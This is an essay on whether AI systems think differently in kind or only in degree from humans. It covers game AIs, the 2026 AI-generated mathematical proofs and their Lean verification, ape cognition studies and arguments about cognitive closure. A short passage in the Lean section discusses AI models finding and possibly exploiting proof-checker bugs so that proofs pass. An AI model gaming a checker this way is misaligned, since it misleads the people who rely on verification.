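The leap in Go may have been a one-off. Bilalić and colleagues compared 11.6 million moves played by leading chess players between 1985 and 2021 with Stockfish's choices. The top 20 players improved fairly steadily over most of that period. Only the best juniors made a marked leap, in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet arrived. Programs that learn as AlphaZero does had no clear effect on the top players by 2021, even though Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player". This is probably because chess players had already studied with superhuman programs for more than ten years, while Go players gained access to such programs very suddenly. In both games, people seem to have learned what they could from the machines fairly quickly and then remained far behind them.

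Understanding AI's essay argues that chess misleads people about AI in general. Its rules are simple and both players can see the whole board, so a program can always improve by calculating more. Most important work depends on knowledge that people gain slowly by trial and error, as when Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials for the filament of a light bulb. A physics student who has reached the frontier after 20 textbooks won't get beyond it by reading another 180. For the same reason, the essay predicts that AI will level off near human performance at many tasks.

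AlphaZero is a counterexample to part of this argument, because it went beyond what humans knew about chess and Go without training on human games or writing. It could play millions of games against itself because each one took little time and ended in a definite result. The argument is much stronger for tasks in which each trial takes months or people can't agree on whether it succeeded. That may be why games are still, according to *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, a rare example of machines changing how people solve problems.

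Go is also unusually easy for people to explore, because its rules are exact and players learn the result within hours. They can replay the game to find their mistakes, and rivals copy whatever works. If professionals could miss so much under these conditions, people have probably missed more in subjects where mistakes are harder to see. Mathematics is in between, because a computer can check a finished proof, but mathematicians have no list of legal moves to choose from when looking for one.

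## The mathematical proofs found by AI in 2026

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about the *unit distance* problem, which is to find how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called this the first result an AI had produced on its own that he found exciting in itself. By the end of November, AI models had settled several problems on which specialists had spent whole careers. The models may have thought in a way that people cannot, or they may have done what mathematicians already do, but with more speed, knowledge and patience.

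### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in mathematics, theoretical computer science and mathematical physics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counts 372 results among them, while *Transformation*, a weekly news column in Quanta Magazine, counts 377. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven of these problems, none of which anyone had solved before.

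The manuscripts vary in quality. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a misplaced minus sign and corrected another 14, according to Huxiu's *MIT团队赶在OpenAI公布前发布唯一博弈猜想相关95页证明，AI数学研究优先权争议升温* (2026). About 45 per cent came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. But Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that the code in around 38 of 290 cases does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. So the release contains some theorems that are certainly true and others that people still have to check.

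The model also answered a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, and its answer was the opposite of what most people in the field expected. It also found a way to multiply two *n*-digit numbers in about *n* (log *n*)^0.9999999999999 steps, which broke a barrier of about *n* log *n* steps that had stood since the 1960s. Aaronson gives the number of 9s only approximately. With the exponent as written, and ignoring constant factors, the method would save less than one part in a trillion on numbers with a billion digits. A model can therefore find an idea that people missed for half a century, even where there is almost no room left for improvement.

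### The Unique Games Conjecture

The most celebrated result in the release was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002 as a doctoral student. A *unique game* is a puzzle with many variables, each of which takes one of *k* values. Each constraint links two variables, and choosing a value for either one leaves exactly one acceptable value for the other.

If some assignment satisfies every constraint, an algorithm can easily find it by picking a variable, trying each of its *k* values in turn, and following the constraints to every connected variable. This method fails if the best assignment satisfies only 99 per cent of the constraints. After the algorithm follows 100 constraints, the chance that the best assignment satisfies all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and there is no sign of which ones it violates.

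The conjecture says that no clever method can get around this. For any small numbers ε and δ there is a *k* for which it is NP-hard to tell apart two kinds of puzzle:

- those in which some assignment satisfies at least 1 − ε of the constraints, and
- those in which no assignment satisfies more than δ of them.

A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nearly all experts believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems. When ε and δ are both 0.01, the task is to tell puzzles that are 99 per cent solvable from puzzles that are 1 per cent solvable.

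The conjecture matters because it implies that many optimisation problems are NP-hard to approximate beyond a certain accuracy. For example, suppose we want to divide the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The best fast method guarantees about 87.8 per cent of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard.

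Researchers usually prove that a puzzle is hard by rewriting a known hard puzzle in its form. The rewriting relies on an error-correcting code, which records a value with so much redundancy that testing a few symbols can show whether the record is genuine. The classic choice is the *long code*, which encodes the *i*-th of *k* values as the *i*-th bit of every *k*-bit string. With ten possible values, each encoding takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 bits.

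A *noise test* then picks a random string, flips each of its bits with probability ε, and checks whether the table has the same entry for both strings. A genuine table passes with probability 1 − ε, because its two entries differ only if the *i*-th bit flipped. A table that records the majority bit of each string doesn't encode any value, and for large *k* it passes with probability

1 − arccos(1 − 2ε) / π.

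With ε = 0.1, the genuine table passes 90 per cent of the time and the false one about 80 per cent. Researchers can use gaps like this to show that a problem is hard to approximate.

The conjecture itself was harder to prove. In the puzzles known to be hard, several values of one variable could match the same value of another, whereas a unique game allows only one match. In 2010 Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer found an algorithm that solves unique games faster than any known algorithm solves typical NP-hard problems, which restricted the kinds of proof that could work. Many experts doubted that the conjecture was true. In 2018 a team including Khot finished proving a weaker version, in which each value leaves two possibilities instead of one.

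The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for many years. On the night of the release, she texted him that the paper introduces a "completely new bizarre code with a noise test". The code is recursive, meaning it is built from smaller versions of itself. It is neither the long code nor the more compact "short code", both of which researchers had tried. She called it "some alien craziness". She also complained that the paper uses earlier work without discussing why known impossibility results don't rule this out.

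Moshkovitz called the code new, but experts had been following the plan of encoding values and testing them with noise for years. She suspected that another proof might use a more natural code. Her comments were first impressions of a badly written paper, so they are better evidence that the construction is unfamiliar than that humans could not have invented it.

Human experts were also inventing codes. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced* (2026) reports that on 11 September Dor Minzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology heard rumours of OpenAI's proof and hurried to publish his own team's work. Three days later, according to Huxiu, he and two students, Yumiao Fei and Shuo Wang, posted a 95-page paper that used their own new code to prove a related but weaker conjecture. That conjecture allows four matches where a unique game allows one.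 Minzer had worked on such problems for seven years.

### How Lean checks a proof

No mathematician can verify every result she relies on, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Lean addresses it by splitting a proof into steps so small that checking them takes no insight. A person or an AI writes the theorem and its proof in a programming language. A small program called the *kernel* then accepts a step only if it follows from axioms, definitions and earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. For example, it accepts "*n* is even" if earlier steps have established "if *n*² is even, then *n* is even" and "*n*² is even".

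Xena lists four questions to ask before trusting such a check:

1. *Does the formal statement match the theorem that people have in mind?* Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a careless version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.
2. *Does the code compile?* Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines in which Anthropic's model Claude had formalised a proof of Fermat's theorem. He needed a machine with 500 gigabytes.
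3. *Does the code prove that statement?* It might prove something else with a similar name or altered definitions.
4. *Is the proof valid?* It might exploit a bug in the kernel.

People still have to answer the first question, which can take a lot of work. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines.

The fourth became more pressing in 2026, when AI models got good at finding bugs in proof checkers. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains the main defence, which is to run the same proof through several independently written checkers in the hope that no bug affects them all. Breitner also created a checker that has itself been formally proved correct. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

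A successful check guarantees that the formal proof is correct, but not that the explanation that comes with it is. In September, OpenAI announced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which shows that the result's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof. A reader could study the written proof closely and learn little about why the Lean proof works.

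### The Riemann hypothesis and the polynomial Hirsch conjecture

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers *s*. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains, Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line, where the real part of *s* is ½. This gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

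On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several checkers had accepted it. Alpöge did not publish a written version because the drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take over 34 years to read at 20 pages a day.

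Alpöge worked with Claude on this proof for months. Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) reports that, by his account, he set the direction and Claude proposed the crucial chain of "theta lifts". Theta lifts are an established technique for carrying certain functions from one mathematical setting to another, so at least part of the novelty is in how Claude linked them. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

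The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is about shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. You can get from any corner of a cube to any other in at most three steps, where each step follows one edge. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, and 6 − 3 = 3. The original Hirsch conjecture was that *n* − *d* steps are always enough for a shape with *n* sides in *d* dimensions. Francisco Santos refuted it in 2010 with a shape that needs 1.05(*n* − *d*) steps, as Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* Researchers then asked whether some polynomial in *n* and *d*, such as *n*²*d*, is always enough, and most were not confident of either answer.

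On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no polynomial is enough. According to an answer Huiberts got from an AI model, the smallest shape in the construction has 10^(10¹⁹) dimensions. That is a 1 followed by 10¹⁹ zeros, which would take more than 300 billion years to type at one zero per second. Nobody could have found this shape by trying examples, but mathematicians often reason about objects this large using instructions for building them.

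In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Gil Kalai (2026) recalls leading an open online collaboration on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2010 and another in 2015 and 2016 on the sunflower conjecture, a question about patterns in collections of sets. Neither collaboration succeeded, but OpenAI's papers later settled both problems on the same day.

### What mathematicians have understood so far

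Mathematicians quickly understood the unit distance result. The model had used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, but people improved substantially on its answer within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

The October papers have been much harder to understand. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that no human seemed to have understood more than a few of the proofs. According to Quanta's column, understanding them would probably take months if not years. Chaim Goodman-Strauss, an expert on tilings, told Quanta that a paper about a three-dimensional tile contained some new ideas but was needlessly difficult to read. Mihalis Dafermos, who studies the mathematics of black holes, found several papers in his field too vague to count as proofs.

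*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), a paper by seven specialists in formal proof, calls most of the October write-ups "impenetrable". The specialists say much the same of OpenAI's written argument about the Navier–Stokes equations, although they have little doubt that the result is correct. They contrast these with the unit distance result and Anthropic's work on how densely the zeros of the zeta function can lie, both of which other mathematicians understood and built on.

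Some of this difficulty comes from poor writing. Moshkovitz could not read the Unique Games paper without AI help, but when she asked a model what the noise test guarantees, it assembled an answer from claims scattered across the paper. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a report that somebody asked Claude for a better-written version of the proof and got one. According to the same report, people will produce enlightening accounts of these proofs, but it will take time.

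The Riemann proof is the extreme case, as no human has read all of its code, according to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026). McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". On a first look, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, could identify some of the areas the proof draws on, including arithmetic geometry. Aaronson expects that distilling its ideas will take years.

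Early proofs are often ugly, whether a person or an AI finds them. Tao argues that the most valuable stage comes later, when a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". A proof that looks alien at first may therefore look ordinary once somebody has simplified it, or it may go on looking alien if nobody can find a shorter one.

### New thinking or faster thinking?

By the strict definition, all these proofs differ from human work only in degree, because a formal proof is a finite string of symbols. A person with unlimited time and paper could write out every possible string in order of length, check each by Lean's rules, and eventually reach a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if one exists. The search is impractical, since 50 symbols form about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 characters alone. The reason is also uninteresting, because the person could follow this procedure without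 having any of the ideas in the proof.

A more useful question is whether people can learn why a proof works and then use its ideas themselves. Mathematicians did this with the unit distance result within weeks, so the AI's ability in that case differed from theirs only in degree. Chess grandmasters similarly learned some of AlphaZero's plans.

The evidence from the later proofs also tends to support this view. The Unique Games proof uses a strange code within a familiar plan, and the Riemann proof uses known techniques on an enormous scale. Minzer's team was inventing a code for a related problem at the same time. But this evidence is biased, because people first recognise the parts of a proof they already know, and they will describe the most foreign parts of those 17 million lines last.

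The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years and the unit distance problem for 80, despite large rewards in money or fame for anyone who solved them. The experts' long failure could be evidence that the proofs needed a new kind of cognitive capability, but we would also expect it if they needed more knowledge than one person can hold. Few people could master 50 years of number theory in detail, though somebody has mastered each part. A model with knowledge of all the parts can try combinations that no specialist would think of, which is closer to Bostrom's collective superintelligence than to a mind with new concepts.

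A clear sign of a difference in kind would be a proof that experts could check line by line but could not use, even with the best explanations available. They could not say which parts mattered or what would happen if an assumption changed. The Riemann proof meets that description for now, but nobody has had time to study it properly. Whether such a proof could exist depends on universality.

The proofs are better evidence about how much room there is to improve on human performance. A model that attempted most of the problems only once found several hundred results that mathematicians had missed, so human performance at proving theorems was far from the best possible. This is also evidence against the exploration argument's assumption that a long search finds most of what there is to find. Mathematicians had probably spent little time on some of the 4,000 problems, but they had worked on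 the famous ones a great deal.

### Problems without a checker

Most subjects have no equivalent of Lean. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They tested whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research and write it up, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

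The mathematical results fit this pattern fairly well. Khot, Riemann, Hirsch and Erdős had already posed the questions precisely enough that an answer would be either right or wrong. The models did worst at explanation, which has no such test. Still, the readable version of the Unique Games proof suggests that some of the bad writing came from a lack of effort rather than ability. Kapoor and colleagues also describe their findings as first results and plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

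If the gap persists, theorem-proving may be as poor a guide as chess to how well AI will do open-ended work. Mathematics includes such work too, such as deciding which conjectures are worth making and which definitions will still be useful in 50 years. A proof checker can't settle either question.

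## Apes, humans and thoughts a mind may be unable to think

Chimpanzees have used tools for thousands and perhaps millions of years, according to ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024). A chimpanzee that could reason about this record might use the exploration argument to conclude that chimpanzee brains have probably shown most of what they can do, because chimpanzees have tried many things for a very long time and no new kind of ability has appeared. That conclusion may well be true. But the chimpanzee would be wrong to infer that no mind could do anything of a new kind, because humans, a related species, do algebra and build rockets.

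The step from apes to humans is the clearest known case of a change in minds that made new kinds of thought possible. Whether another such step could follow depends partly on what changed the first time.

### Sixteen tasks for children and apes

Human brains are about three times as large as those of the other great apes. Perhaps a bigger brain does everything better, from remembering to planning. According to the *cultural intelligence hypothesis*, young humans instead have a special talent for communicating with others and learning from them, which they use to acquire most of their other advantages. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these explanations on children too young for reading or school.

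Researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks involved objects, such as tracking a hidden reward as it moved. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
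| Using a noise to find a hidden reward | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution that someone demonstrated | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Seeing what a person was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The children only matched the chimpanzees on the physical tasks overall, but scored twice as high on the social ones. If a bigger brain improved every ability, they should have led on both. However, the children did do better at three physical tasks that involved judging causes, such as the one with the noise. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the basic human talent may be for understanding hidden causes in general, including the thoughts behind other people's actions.

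The tie on physical tasks may also depend on age, since the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) describes a later study by Victoria Wobber and colleagues that compared children and apes of the same ages, from two to four. The two groups were about equal on physical tasks at age two, but then the children improved and the apes did not.

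Results from other animals suggest that the tasks miss something important. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar results for ravens. If monkeys, ravens and chimpanzees all score similarly on a test, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence that their general intelligence is equal.

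### The chimpanzee that beat the students

In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu remembered numerals better than people did. Five numerals appeared on a touch screen for 210 milliseconds and then turned into white squares, which the player had to touch in the order of the numerals they had replaced. Ayumu was right nearly 80 per cent of the time and university students about 40 per cent, according to Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*. Matsuzawa suggested that Ayumu had something like a photographic memory.

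But Ayumu had practised for many sessions, while the students had no practice. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) let two people practise, and both matched him. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two students who did better than Ayumu, according to *Humans 1, Chimps 0* (Collins, 2024). Read and colleagues put the trained students' accuracy at 90 per cent.

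Chimpanzees may still have some advantage. Matsuzawa also reported that Ayumu could recall eight numerals with about 80 per cent accuracy, a harder task than the one on which Silberberg and Kearns' volunteers caught up. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, Ayumu touched each numeral after about 0.7 seconds, while people took 1 to 1.5 seconds, but those people were again untrained. The apparent limit of human memory in 2007 was mostly a lack of practice at a task people had had no reason to practise.

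### Brains or culture?

Read and colleagues think the main difference between chimpanzees and humans is in working memory. They estimate that a chimpanzee can hold about two items in mind, give or take one, and an adult human about seven, give or take two. Their best evidence comes from nut-cracking, which requires combining an anvil, a nut and a hammer. At Bossou in Guinea, a quarter of chimpanzees never learn to do this, although they watch others do it every day. Some of these put the nut on a stone and hit it with a fist, while others leave it on the ground and hit it with a stone. At Taï in Ivory Coast, the anvils are tree roots that never move, so the chimpanzees have only the nut and the hammer to keep in mind, and all of them learn.

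The difference this explanation relies on may be smaller than two against seven. Read and colleagues also cite an estimate that people can hold only about four items without memory strategies, close to what Chase and Ericsson found for Steve Faloon. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees had to remember which boxes they had already searched. The best of them remembered at least four, and one remembered more than seven. Read and colleagues object that the researchers compared the best chimpanzees with average children. This is a fair criticism of a claim about the species, but even one such chimpanzee is hard to reconcile with a limit of three.

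Another candidate is memory for order. European Scientist's *Learning sequential information separates humans from other primates* reports research suggesting that great apes lack the human ability to remember sequences, which language and planning require.

Other researchers emphasise what people learn from one another. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills. *Socio-cultural brain reprogramming* (Żuromski and Pacholik-Żuromska, 2024) quotes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who writes that we stand "on the shoulders of a very large pyramid of hobbits". He means that a large enough group of ordinary people can slowly accumulate what no member could have invented alone.

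These accounts partly answer different questions. MacLean (2016) separates what accumulated culture has done for human thinking from how humans became so cultural. Culture alone can't explain the second. People have raised chimpanzees in their homes and spent years teaching them signs, but no chimpanzee has learned a full human language. Something in the human brain must enable a child to absorb the culture around it. Once that ability existed, bigger brains and richer cultures could each have increased the benefit of the other, a runaway process that *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* discusses.

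Other animals accumulate culture too. Humpback whales' songs, for example, spread between groups and become more complex over time. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, argue that human culture is special because it can keep growing without any apparent end. This makes universality more plausible, but growth can be endless without reaching everything, just as the sequence of even numbers never ends but contains no odd numbers.

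The step from apes to humans therefore supports two opposite predictions. If a moderate change in the brain made new kinds of thought possible once, a larger change in a machine might do so again. But if the change took humans past a threshold into open-ended learning, there may be no second threshold. We can't tell from a single example which prediction is right.

### Problems and mysteries

If chimpanzees can't think some human thoughts, there may also be thoughts that humans can't think. The philosopher Jerry Fodor claimed in 1983 that there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think" (reported in *Human intelligence*, Boudry 2019, which criticizes the idea). Fodor reasoned that any mind has a particular structure, and that a structure that makes some ideas easy to reach is likely to put others out of reach.

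The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes *problems*, which human minds are equipped to solve even if nobody has yet done so, from *mysteries*, which human minds are not equipped to solve. He gives the example of a rat, which can learn many mazes but not one in which it must turn at every prime-numbered junction. Chomsky thinks that whatever gives a mind its abilities also limits it. A child learns a language quickly because its brain is already set up for languages of a certain kind, and the same set-up would make a very different kind hard or impossible to learn.

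Colin McGinn applied the idea of cognitive closure to consciousness. We know our experiences by introspection and our brains through the senses, but neither shows how the two are connected. McGinn infers that a natural explanation exists and that humans will never find it. The biological argument for such limits is that evolution shaped human brains for survival, as it did dogs' brains. No dog will understand prime numbers, so it would be surprising if humans could understand everything.

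The biological argument shows that we have no guarantee of understanding everything, but it doesn't show that any particular thing is beyond our understanding. As Boudry points out, human brains did not evolve to discover their own origins, yet people discovered them.

### Are mathematics and language too narrow?

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), the physicist David Wolpert tries to make a more general case for closure. He notes that brains use more energy for their weight than almost any other organ, so natural selection should have given humans little more intelligence than their ancestors needed. If understanding the universe takes an ability that never helped anyone survive and isn't a by-product of one that did, humans probably lack it.

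Wolpert also argues that because every other species lacks some ability needed to understand physical reality fully, humans almost certainly lack one too, by a rule like Laplace's rule of succession. With a billion other species, the rule would give us about a one in a billion chance of being the exception. But it would also have given the next species about a one in a billion chance of inventing mathematics, since none of the others had. The argument depends on humans being a typical species, and mathematics is one of the things that make us unusual.

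A more interesting argument is that the form of our mathematics may limit what we notice about reality. Every mathematical statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite list, and every proof is a finite sequence of statements. Even when mathematicians study infinitely long statements, they describe them in finite ones. Human language has the same form, and people developed it to talk to one another, not to describe the universe. Reality may happen to fit this form, or we may notice only the parts that do. Ants, similarly, might think they had a complete theory of the world if they could describe everything they noticed in terms of scent trails.

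Wolpert asks whether some concepts are as basic as the idea of a question, and as far beyond us as questions are beyond a paramecium, a single-celled organism. This would be a stronger form of closure than McGinn's, because we would not know what we were missing.

Finite strings may not be unique to human language, though. DNA stored information in a four-letter alphabet billions of years before anyone spoke. Stephen Wolfram, the creator of Mathematica, suggests a general reason. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), he argues that a mind has to package its thoughts into separate, stable units to keep them for long or pass them to another mind. Small errors build up when a continuous quantity is copied repeatedly, whereas a copier can correct a slightly misshapen letter.

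Digital computers also work with finite strings of symbols, and even the 17-million-line Riemann proof is a finite string. If such strings can't capture most of reality, an AI that runs on ordinary chips has the same limitation.

Wolpert describes mathematical hierarchies in which each level is more powerful than the one below. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Adding one of these as a new axiom gives a stronger system, which leaves other true statements unproved, and so on without end. Computers can be ranked in a similar way. We can imagine one with an "oracle" that instantly answers questions no ordinary computer could ever answer, then one with a stronger oracle. We can therefore define minds that are more powerful in kind than a person with paper, but nobody knows how to build an oracle, and making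 chips faster would not produce one.

Wolpert also doubts that culture has given humans any wholly new type of ability, rather than just expanding the abilities they started with. If he is right, this supports the exploration argument's claim about brains but undermines the claim that no other mind could go further.

### What a bigger brain might add

Wolfram asks what would change if brains stayed much as they are but had far more neurons. His central idea is *computational irreducibility*. Astronomers can predict an eclipse a century ahead without following the Moon through every orbit, because there is a shortcut. Many other processes, including some very simple computer programs, have no shortcut, and the only general way to find out what happens at the millionth step is to run all million steps.

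According to Wolfram, brains cope with the world by finding "pockets of reducibility", regular parts of it where shortcuts work. A concept is a name for one of these pockets. Human languages each have about 30,000 common words, but an artificial neural network can contain millions of patterns that act somewhat like concepts. Most of these patterns have no word in any language.

A bigger brain could presumably use more concepts and say in one word what takes us a phrase. Its language would be faster but less flexible, and would take longer to learn. With a larger working memory, it could follow more deeply nested sentences. It might also control more moving parts at once than we can. People could not fly quadcopters, drones with four rotors, until digital controllers made most of the rotor adjustments.

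Most of this would be a difference in degree. Wolfram finds that very abstract ideas usually do not feel different in structure once he understands them, because familiar patterns of reasoning still work. But this evidence is biased, because nobody can report how an idea feels if they never understood it.

A different design might matter more than a larger brain. Humans seem to have a single stream of conscious thought, while Wolfram imagines a mind whose lines of thought branch and merge, which adding neurons alone would not produce. No finite brain, however large, would escape computational irreducibility, so even a superintelligence could follow some processes only step by step.

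### Universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that humans are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood. An ordinary computer can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks a mind that can create explanations is likewise limited only by speed and memory, and technology can extend both. In his view, claiming that some things would remain beyond us even with such technology is like appealing to the supernatural.

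Others argue that although humans can fly and launch rockets, which chimpanzees could never do, it is hard to name anything useful that a superintelligence could do and human civilisation could never manage, even if it had until the end of the universe. They think a superintelligence would just be more efficient. One reply is that no chimpanzee could have named rockets. Defenders of universality answer that human language can describe any problem, so we should at least be able to state the problems we can't solve. That answer assumes that everything worth describing fits into language, which Wolpert questions.

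It may also seem suspicious that the threshold of universality should lie just below the human level. Defenders have a good explanation: the first species to cross such a threshold would soon start to accumulate knowledge, so it would be asking these questions before it had evolved much further. This explains why we would be near a threshold if one exists, but it isn't evidence that one exists or that there are none above it.

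Boudry's case against closure is more cautious than Deutsch's. He argues that McGinn and others who share his view, whom he calls "mysterians", run several kinds of limit together:

- *Never finding a theory and never grasping it.* Physicists have a theory of quantum mechanics that makes extremely accurate predictions, yet Richard Feynman said that nobody understands it. Boudry and Michael Vlerick ask which of the two McGinn means, because he seems to say both.
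- *A wall and a swamp.* Inquiry might not stop suddenly. It might get slower and slower, with no point at which further progress becomes impossible.
- *A bare brain and an equipped one.* Nobody can see ultraviolet light or picture the whole climate system, but people detect the one with instruments and study the other with computer models.

Boudry also imagines alien scientists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. They might have reported that humans would never learn about bacteria or curved space, because their senses and brains were not made for such things. The aliens would have been wrong, even though human biology has hardly changed since. Anyone who says a problem is beyond human ability therefore has to explain why no combination of tools, mathematics and cooperation could ever help.

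This is a strong reply to McGinn. It is weaker against Fodor, whose argument requires only that some thought be unthinkable, no matter which. Boudry also cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that a dog can't even understand the question whether there is a largest prime, while humans understand the questions that McGinn calls hopeless. But Wolpert is concerned with questions we can't ask. Boudry answers that we can say nothing about those, so it would be arrogant to assume that they will always remain unknown. It would be equally premature to assume that no such questions exist.

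### Thirty-two million years of arithmetic

Deutsch's comparison with computers is partly right because, as with the Turing machine, a person with enough paper can carry out any program. She only has to relate three things at a time, since engineers can build every logical operation from one simple type with two inputs and one output. (It is tempting to connect this with Read's chimpanzees, which struggle to combine three objects, but that is speculation.)

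The time this takes is another matter. A program of 10¹⁵ steps, about a second's work for a modern AI chip, would take a person working at one step a second

10¹⁵ ÷ (3.16 × 10⁷ seconds per year) ≈ 32 million years,

without sleep or mistakes. That is roughly a hundred times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. Even GPT2-XL, the small language model that Tuckute's team used, needs about 3 billion steps to produce one word or part of a word, or some 95 years by hand.

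Cooperation helps if the work can be split up. Eight billion people, each doing one step a second, could finish 10¹⁵ steps in about 35 hours. But they would need about 340 years to match what the chip does in a day, and many programs can't be split up this way.

Even someone who finished the calculation might not understand it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a person in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without knowing any Chinese. Critics replied that the whole system of person, book and notes understands Chinese even if the person does not. Neither view supports universality, the claim that *human minds* can understand anything, because even if the whole system understands Chinese, the person is only one part of it.

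It is possible to predict something correctly without understanding it. Suppose that whether a crop fails depends on 20 yes-or-no conditions, and that no rule is simpler than a list of every combination and its result. The list would have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows, or about 21,000 pages at 50 rows a page. A farmer could look up any combination in a minute or two and always be right, but she would not understand why crops fail. Neither would a machine that stored the whole list, because the list contains no pattern to understand.

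A thought closed to humans would have to fall between this list and an ordinary scientific law. It would need enough structure for some mind to find a shortcut, but one that people could neither hold in mind nor break into parts they could grasp one at a time. People are good at breaking things up, as Faloon did with his digits and mathematicians do with definitions. The retinal networks might use patterns that people cannot break up this way, but nobody has shown that they do.

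For many practical purposes, a difference in degree this large works like a difference in kind. If a machine can find a medicine in a day and people would need 32 million years, it does not matter to a patient that people could have found it eventually. But the distinction does matter once the machine has the answer. If the difference is only one of degree, the machine may be able to give a short explanation that people could check, use and build on. If it is one of kind, people could still use the medicine but would have to take the reasoning on trust.

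### What would count as evidence

Wolpert suggests that humans could ask their more intelligent successors whether there are things humans can't conceive of. The answer alone would prove little, but people could ask the machine to teach them. Suppose it used some method reliably and spent years trying to explain it to able, well-paid people who had every aid they wanted. If none of them could ever apply the method to a new case, that would be serious evidence against universality. The evidence would be stronger if a smaller machine learned the method from the same lessons, because poor explanations could then not be blamed for the failure. Schut's team used a similar check on AlphaZero's chess concepts.

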